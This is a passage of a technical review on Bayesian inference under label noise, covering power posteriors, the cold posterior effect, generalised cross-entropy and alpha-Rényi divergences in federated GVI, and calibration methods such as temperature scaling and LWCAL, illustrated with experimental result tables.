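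The cold posterior effect has causes other than curation. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci (2021) found no cold posterior effect in a real curated dataset, although artificial curation could produce one. Data augmentation and bad priors each produced the effect on their own. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) also concludes that the effect has several causes, and links them to underfitting or to overestimating the noise in the labels. One therefore cannot infer the noise rate from the power that works best.

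### How much the power matters for prediction

For many models, the power hardly affects predictions once there is a moderate amount of data. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves that the predictions for all powers in a fixed positive range converge to those of the best-fitting parameter value. The proof assumes that predictions change smoothly with the parameters and that the posterior concentrates, but it doesn't assume that the model is correct. It also covers posteriors built from other losses.

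In the logistic regression with 1,000 noisy labels and the prior N(0, 1), lowering the power from 1 to 0.1 changes the predicted probability of class 1 at x = 1 from 64% to 63%, while the clean frequency is 73%. McLatchie and colleagues conclude more generally that a power can't repair the miscalibration that a wrong model causes. The power still determines the width of the posterior over θ, which matters when the goal is to learn θ itself.

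Small samples are an exception, and Bayesian neural networks may be another, since they never meet the theorem's assumptions. In the earlier example, where ordinary VI memorises a false label, any power below 0.65 prevents the memorisation. A power can therefore improve accuracy when a network has many weights and few examples, but it also makes rare correct labels harder to learn, just as a lower α in the prior term does.

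### Choosing settings when the validation labels are noisy

Researchers usually choose a power, the δ of GCE, or the α of a divergence by trying several values and comparing them on held-out data. For the power, this can give erratic results even with clean data. Ray and colleagues applied several rules for choosing the power to simulated linear regressions and to US census data on wages. An infinite power ignores the prior and gives the maximum-likelihood estimate.

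| Rule | Simulation, correct model | Simulation, omitted variable | Wage data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out squared error | Approaches a constant | Approaches a constant | Large, sometimes infinite |
| Leave-one-out log loss | Infinite in about half the runs, otherwise falls towards 0 | Falls roughly as 1/n | Infinite |
| One train–test split, squared error | Infinite in about half the runs, otherwise falls towards 0 | Same | Sometimes infinite, otherwise falls towards 0 |
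| SafeBayes | Approaches a constant | Approaches a constant | Close to 1 |

One would expect this instability if many powers predicted equally well, because chance would then decide which one scored best. McLatchie and colleagues call the search for a predictively optimal power ill-defined for this reason.

The choice of δ matters more because it changes what the model learns, and that choice depends heavily on the validation score. In the earlier example with ten non-overlapping classes and 20% symmetric noise, a flexible network gives the true class a probability of 0.8 under log loss and 0.9999 under GCE at δ = 0.7. The NLLs are 0.22 and 0.0001 on clean labels, but 0.94 and 2.39 on noisy validation labels. Choosing δ by NLL on the noisy labels therefore selects the log-loss model, which is worse on clean labels.

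Accuracy is safer under symmetric noise. The error rate is a symmetric loss because any predicted class is wrong for nine of the ten possible labels. By the identity of Ghosh and colleagues, accuracy on the noisy labels is 0.022 + 0.778 times accuracy on clean ones. Two networks with clean accuracies of 90% and 88% therefore score 72.2% and 70.7% on the noisy labels. The better network still scores higher, but the gap is smaller, so detecting it takes a larger validation set.

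Class-dependent noise can reverse the order. In the example where 40% of class 1 is mislabelled, predicting class 0 at x = 1 matches 56% of the recorded labels but only 27% of the true ones. More validation data with the same noise would make the wrong choice more certain.

Coverage-based rules adjust the posterior until its intervals contain the target as often as they should. In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) fixed the power at 1/n and used held-out coverage to decide how many directions in a neural network's weight space to treat as uncertain. On concrete-strength data, three directions were enough for 90% intervals to reach their target coverage. At a power of 1, even with 50 directions, the intervals covered only about 60% of the held-out values.

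With noisy labels, the target of such a rule is wrong. Under 20% symmetric noise over ten classes, a model that always identifies the true class would have to list 5.5 classes on average to include the recorded label 90% of the time. Rules that calibrate intervals for the parameter have the same problem, because those intervals cover θ* rather than θ₀.

Another proposal, from Zafar and Nicholls, is to simulate data from the fitted model and choose the smallest power at which the real data do not look unusually improbable by comparison. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, shows that this check can fail completely in linear regression with normal noise. If the noise variance is unknown and has a standard uninformative prior, the check's result depends on the number of observations, the number of predictors and the power, but not on the data. The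 rule then usually picks the smallest candidate power. In Le's simulations, some with contaminated data, this made 90% intervals 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those obtained by selecting the power on held-out data. The exact result doesn't carry over to classification, but a flexible classifier that has learned the noisy label frequencies would pass the check anyway.

A small set of clean labels avoids all of these problems. For a classifier that is 90% accurate, 500 clean labels give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Under the symmetric noise above, the same precision requires about 1,800 noisy labels, even if the noise rate is known. Plentiful noisy labels can replace the clean set for comparing accuracy if their errors are symmetric, but not if the errors depend on the class or the settings are chosen by NLL.

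The clean set should be a random sample of the inputs, with experts resolving the difficult cases. Keeping only the images on which annotators agree would repeat the curation that Aitchison describes. It would remove the ambiguous images on which GCE is overconfident, and so favour a δ and a power that are too high for the data the classifier will be used on.

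## What experiments with corrupted labels show about accuracy and calibration

Of the studies covered here, only *Federated Generalised Variational Inference*, by Mildner and colleagues, corrupts training labels and then changes the prior divergence and the loss separately. It adapts GVI to federated learning, in which several clients, such as hospitals, train one model together without sharing their data.

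### Sharing a posterior between clients

A central server holds the current posterior q, which starts as the prior. Each round has four steps:

1. Each client divides its own earlier contribution out of q. This leaves the cavity distribution, which combines the prior with what the other clients have learned.
2. The client finds a new posterior by minimising its expected loss plus a divergence from the cavity, which takes the place of the prior.
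3. The client sends the server the log ratio of its new posterior to q, scaled down so that the clients don't overshoot together.
4. The server adds up these updates and computes a new q, using a divergence from the original prior.

With log loss and KL throughout, this is an existing method, partitioned variational inference (PVI). If there is only one client, the cavity is the prior and the procedure reduces to ordinary GVI.

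Mildner and colleagues prove that the server's posterior is robust if every client uses a robust loss. Robust here means that a tiny amount of contamination at any one data point, however extreme, has an effect on the posterior that is bounded relative to the amount of contamination. The theorem requires KL at the server, KL divided by a constant at the clients, and a family containing all distributions, so it does not cover D_AR or the mean-field Gaussians in the neural-network experiments.

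The theorem also does not explain why GCE should beat log loss on images. Pixel values are bounded, so the log loss on any one image grows no faster than a power of the size of the weights. A Gaussian prior shrinks fast enough to offset this growth, so log loss also meets the theorem's conditions. The guarantee concerns extreme inputs, but flipped labels do harm even on ordinary images.

### MNIST with 10% wrong labels

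Mildner and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the MNIST training images, giving all the mislabelled images in a class the same wrong label, and left the test labels clean. Their Bayesian networks had one hidden layer of 200 units. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Ten clients | Three clients | One client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss and KL | 95.56 | 96.68 | 96.96 |
| D_AR instead of KL | 96.36 | 97.13 | – |
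| GCE instead of log loss | 97.06 | 98.04 | – |
| Both changes | 97.50 | 98.13 | 98.13 |

Changing only the loss added 1.50 points with ten clients and 1.36 with three, while changing only the divergence added 0.80 and 0.45. When the loss was already generalized cross-entropy (GCE), switching to the alpha-Rényi divergence (D_AR) added 0.44 points with ten clients but only 0.09 with three, which is about as much as the results varied between runs.

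The loss had the larger effect, which fits the separate roles that Knoblauch and colleagues describe for the loss and the divergence, but changing only the divergence to D_AR also helped. The argument that the divergence stops mattering depends on having far more data than parameters, and this network has about 159,000 weights for 60,000 training images.

The experiments don't show how much of D_AR's gain would remain outside federated learning, because no single-client run changes only one part, and the single-client GVI result presumably changes both. FedAvg, which averages ordinary networks and has no posterior, scored 96.64% with ten clients, slightly above D_AR alone, although its networks had two hidden layers.

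The table also reports each method's best accuracy over all rounds, measured on the clean test set. This is like stopping training at the best moment, which someone with only noisy labels couldn't identify. It probably hides some of the damage from memorised errors, so it may understate GCE's advantage.

Mildner and colleagues assigned random wrong labels to 0%, 20% or 40% of the Fashion-MNIST training images. They varied the GCE parameter δ but kept the divergence fixed, so the experiment doesn't show what the choice of divergence does.

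A new loss is expected to improve accuracy, and a new divergence is expected to improve how well uncertainty is represented. But the neural-network results mostly test accuracy. They include negative log-likelihood (NLL) only as curves for MNIST and do not include expected calibration error (ECE), so the effect of the alpha-Rényi divergence (D_AR) on calibration remains largely untested.

### Why use α above 1?

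Mildner and colleagues set α to 2.5 for Fashion-MNIST and to 1.5 for a small logistic regression with outliers. They do not give the value for MNIST. Both reported values are above the 0-to-1 range that Knoblauch and colleagues recommend for poor priors, such as the default Gaussian on network weights. The explanations that follow are inferences, not reasons that Mildner and colleagues give.

The most likely explanation is underfitting. When the posterior is narrow, setting α = 2.5 has nearly the same effect as counting every label 2.5 times. This can help mean-field networks with a default prior, as values of α above 1 did in the regression experiments of Knoblauch and colleagues.

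GCE may add to the need for a higher α because it reduces the effect of correct labels as well as false ones. With two classes and δ = 0.7, multiplying by 2.5 raises the push of a label with probability 0.5 from 0.31 to 0.78. The push of a label with probability 0.01 rises only to 0.10, about a tenth of what it would be under log loss. The higher weight could therefore make up for GCE's weak updates while keeping most of its protection against false labels.

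Federated training is another possible explanation. If PVI converges, it reaches a minimum of the same objective whatever the number of clients. But its accuracy fell from 96.96% with one client to 95.56% with ten, which suggests that training was incomplete or had settled in a worse minimum. A higher α lets each client move further from the cavity in one round, which could speed up training.

D_AR's larger gain with ten clients fits this explanation. Near convergence, α should matter *less* with more clients. With ten, the cavity reflects nine tenths of the data, so it is almost as narrow as q. If the original prior is negligible, α = 2.5 then penalizes a shift in the mean 13% less than KL does, compared with 33% less when there are three clients.

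A run with KL/2.5 would help separate these explanations, since it gives the data more weight without changing the form of the divergence. The procedure allows such a run, but the MNIST comparison doesn't include one. Whatever the reason for the gain, a value that helps with 10% errors could hurt with 40%, especially if training continues past the best round.

### Calibrated to which labels?

With ten non-overlapping classes and 20% symmetric noise, a network that has learned the noisy label frequencies exactly is perfectly calibrated to the noisy labels. Its confidence is 80%, but its accuracy on clean labels is 100%, so its ECE on clean labels is 0.20 and its NLL is 0.22.

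A network that gives the true class a probability close to 1, as at GCE's optimum, has the opposite scores, with an ECE near zero on clean labels and 0.20 on noisy ones. Anyone claiming that one method is better calibrated than another therefore has to state which labels the test used.

GCE's confidence is a problem on tasks where the network is often wrong, as Bondugula and colleagues found on CIFAR-100. Accuracy can remain low even when GCE improves it a great deal. Shitara and Ochiai (2026), in *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise 2,731 signs from video and tested them on people absent from the training data. With 20% symmetric noise, GCE raised accuracy from 36.2% under log loss to 46.2%, the highest of the three losses compared. If a network with that accuracy had an average confidence of 90%, for example, its ECE would be at least 0.43.

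GCE raised average accuracy but was less dependable from run to run. Over three runs, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.3 points, compared with 0.4 for log loss.

### Other experiments with Bayesian networks

Thiagarajan and Ghosh (2022), in *Jensen-Shannon Divergence Based Novel Loss Functions for Bayesian Neural Networks*, replaced KL(q‖π) with two versions of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares q and π with an average of the two. Their geometric version reduces to

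(1−α)² KL(q‖π) + α² KL(π‖q).

In this formula, α = 0 gives KL and α = 1 gives reverse KL, which is the reverse of the convention in D_AR. The other version, based on an arithmetic average, has an upper limit for α strictly between 0 and 1.

Thiagarajan and Ghosh report gains on "noise-added" CIFAR-10, which they made by adding random values to the pixels of the training, validation and test images while leaving the labels unchanged. At the highest noise level, the best validation accuracy was 41.78% with a Jensen–Shannon loss and 39.72% with KL. KL with a tuned weight, a kind of control that the federated experiment lacks, reached 40.12%, so most of the gain did not come from changing the strength of the prior term.

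The best weight for KL was 68.9, a much stronger pull towards the prior than in ordinary VI. Setting α to 2.5 weakens that pull. The best strength of the prior term evidently depends on the network and the kind of corruption, so a setting that works for noisy images may not work for noisy labels.

Thiagarajan and Ghosh measured ECE only on images of tissue samples whose labels they had not corrupted. ECE was 0.032 with KL, 0.016 with the geometric version and 0.009 with the arithmetic one, while accuracy was 90.3%, 90.8% and 90.9%. A different divergence from the prior can therefore come with much better calibration at nearly the same accuracy, but it is unknown whether this would also happen with corrupted labels.

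In an experiment that kept KL, the drop in accuracy depended on the kind of label error. Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header*, put small Bayesian networks on top of a pre-trained image model. They corrupted up to 15% of the training labels in two medical and two industrial datasets, then tested on clean labels. Averaged over all their models, random errors reduced accuracy by 1.5%, while errors between similar-looking images reduced it by 6.2%.

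With 15% look-alike errors in the labels, the basic Bayesian version's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 90.7%, and the ordinary network's fell from 98.5% to 90.5%. Adding a posterior therefore made little difference to the final accuracy. The best result, 92.3%, came from co-teaching, in which two networks select examples for each other that are probably labelled correctly.

The Bayesian version also differed slightly from standard VI. Schäfer and colleagues multiplied the KL term by 0.0001 before adding it to the average log loss, but the Bayesian weight is one divided by the number of training examples. For their datasets of 1,069 to 5,712 images, using 0.0001 instead is equivalent to counting each label about 1.8 to 9.4 times. A comparison with another divergence would have to use the same weighting.

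The network's uncertainty also helped find wrong labels. With look-alike errors, a wrong label ranked as more suspicious than a correct one 84% of the time. Checking whether an image's nearest neighbours had the same label worked better, at 92%, and combining the two methods reached 94%.

No published experiment appears to vary α in D_AR under label noise and report ECE. *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters* (2025) considers both KL and an α-Rényi divergence for Bayesian networks, but it measures the divergence between q and the target posterior.

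For a simple model with plenty of data, the calibration error is predictable. In the earlier logistic regression with inputs 1 and −1, 1,000 examples and 20% symmetric noise, the predicted probability of the likelier class is 64%, while its clean frequency is 73%. The clean-label ECE is therefore the same, 0.09, at α = 0.5, under KL and at α = 2.5.

In a large network, α could raise or lower ECE, because it affects both memorisation and underfitting. A useful experiment would test values of α below and above 1, include KL/α as a control, and measure ECE and NLL on clean labels at a stopping point chosen without looking at the test set.

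### Recalibrating with noisy labels

A modeller can adjust a trained network's probabilities instead of changing the posterior. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 lowers confidence. The modeller chooses T using held-out examples. If the labels on those examples are noisy, the network looks less accurate than it is, and the chosen T is too high.

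Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, corrects the measured accuracy before choosing T. Under symmetric noise with rate ρ, noisy accuracy is a linear function of clean accuracy, so Penso can recover the clean accuracy A in each confidence bin from the noisy accuracy Ã:

A = (Ã − ρ/(K−1)) / (1 − ρK/(K−1)).

With ten classes and 20% label noise, correcting for the noise raises an accuracy of 80% on the noisy labels to 100%, and an accuracy of 50% to 61%. The correction requires knowing the average error rate but not which labels are wrong.

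The next table gives ECE in percent on clean test labels for networks trained on clean labels. For the middle two columns, 20% of the labels used to choose T were wrong, and Penso's correction was given this rate.

| Images | No adjustment | Noisy labels | Noisy labels, corrected | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.5 | 11.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Skin lesions | 1.7 | 16.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
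| Colon tissue | 11.5 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Temperature scaling with uncorrected noisy labels did worse than no adjustment on all three datasets. With the correction, it came close to the results with clean labels on two datasets and did slightly better than no adjustment on the third.

Penso also corrupted the training labels and estimated the error rates during training. On the colon images, 20% noise lowered accuracy only from 85.3% to 84.5%. The ECE was 3.4% with no adjustment, 12.5% with scaling on noisy labels, and 2.6% with the correction. A small loss of accuracy therefore doesn't show that the labels are good enough for calibration.

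The correction failed on chest X-rays with 5% noise, giving an ECE of 12.9%, compared with 5.7% when Penso ignored the noise. More than 60% of those images belong to one class, "no finding", and Penso attributes the failure to the difficulty of estimating error rates with such unbalanced classes.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* uses several annotators per example to estimate the rates in two-class problems. If an annotator answers "positive" with probability a for true negatives and b for true positives, the method replaces each label, 0 or 1, with

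(label − a) / (b − a).

At a 20% error rate in both directions, the correction turns a 1 into 1.33 and a 0 into −0.33. These values make no sense individually, but their average is right. However, the correction also multiplies the standard deviation of each label by 1.7 at 20% noise and by 5 at 40%.

One annotator is generally not enough to separate labelling errors from the true proportion of positives. Three annotators can be enough if they are better than chance and make their errors independently given the true class. Two annotators can be enough if the examples also divide into groups with different proportions of positives. Collecting more examples from the same annotators, or taking a majority vote, generally does not remove the bias.

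Both corrections assume that, among examples of the same true class, labels are equally likely to be wrong at every confidence level. Ambiguous images usually have more wrong labels, which breaks this assumption. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong overall, but only 5% are wrong among predictions made with 95% confidence, and those predictions are 95% accurate. Measured against the noisy labels, their accuracy is 90.3%. Correcting for 20% noise raises this to 113%, which Penso's method reduces to 100%, so these well-calibrated predictions look underconfident.

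*LWCAL* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) starts from isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from the original probabilities to the observed frequencies. It gives each label a weight between 0.05 and 1, with less weight for labels to which the model assigns low probability, and does not estimate an error rate. The paper tests this method on nine two-class problems, using random forests, which average many decision trees, with both the training and the calibration labels corrupted. The table gives ECE followed by NLL on clean test labels.

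| Noise rate | No adjustment | Isotonic regression | LWCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.158 / 0.298 | 0.085 / 0.243 | 0.053 / 0.223 |
| 20% | 0.197 / 0.381 | 0.151 / 0.347 | 0.074 / 0.279 |
| 30% | 0.212 / 0.479 | 0.188 / 0.485 | 0.127 / 0.432 |
| 40% | 0.185 / 0.594 | 0.166 / 0.620 | 0.198 / 0.700 |

The weighting works well up to 30% label noise but makes both accuracy and calibration worse at 40%. Its average ECE across all the noisy conditions was 0.113, about twice the 0.057 that isotonic regression achieved with clean calibration labels.

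Like GCE, the method treats labels that contradict the model as probable errors. Suppose 90% of the examples in a group are positive and the model correctly gives each example a 0.9 probability of being positive. With 20% symmetric noise, 74% of the recorded labels are positive. If the median loss is 0.3 and the median absolute deviation is 0.2, the method gives positive labels a weight of 0.66 and negative ones 0.05. This weighting raises the frequency of positive labels from 74% to 97%, past the true 90%, so the model becomes overconfident instead of underconfident.

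The effect of LWCAL also depends on the direction of the label errors. When annotators missed positives more often than they marked negatives as positive, LWCAL lowered the average ECE from 0.185 to 0.146 but raised NLL from 0.428 to 0.450. A cautious version, which moves back towards the original probabilities when the model's predictions disagree with many labels, lowered NLL to 0.410. At 40% noise, even this version had a higher NLL (0.640) than the unadjusted probabilities (0.594). When labels are that inconsistent, Liu and colleagues recommend collecting cleaner ones, modelling the errors, or not basing decisions on probability thresholds.
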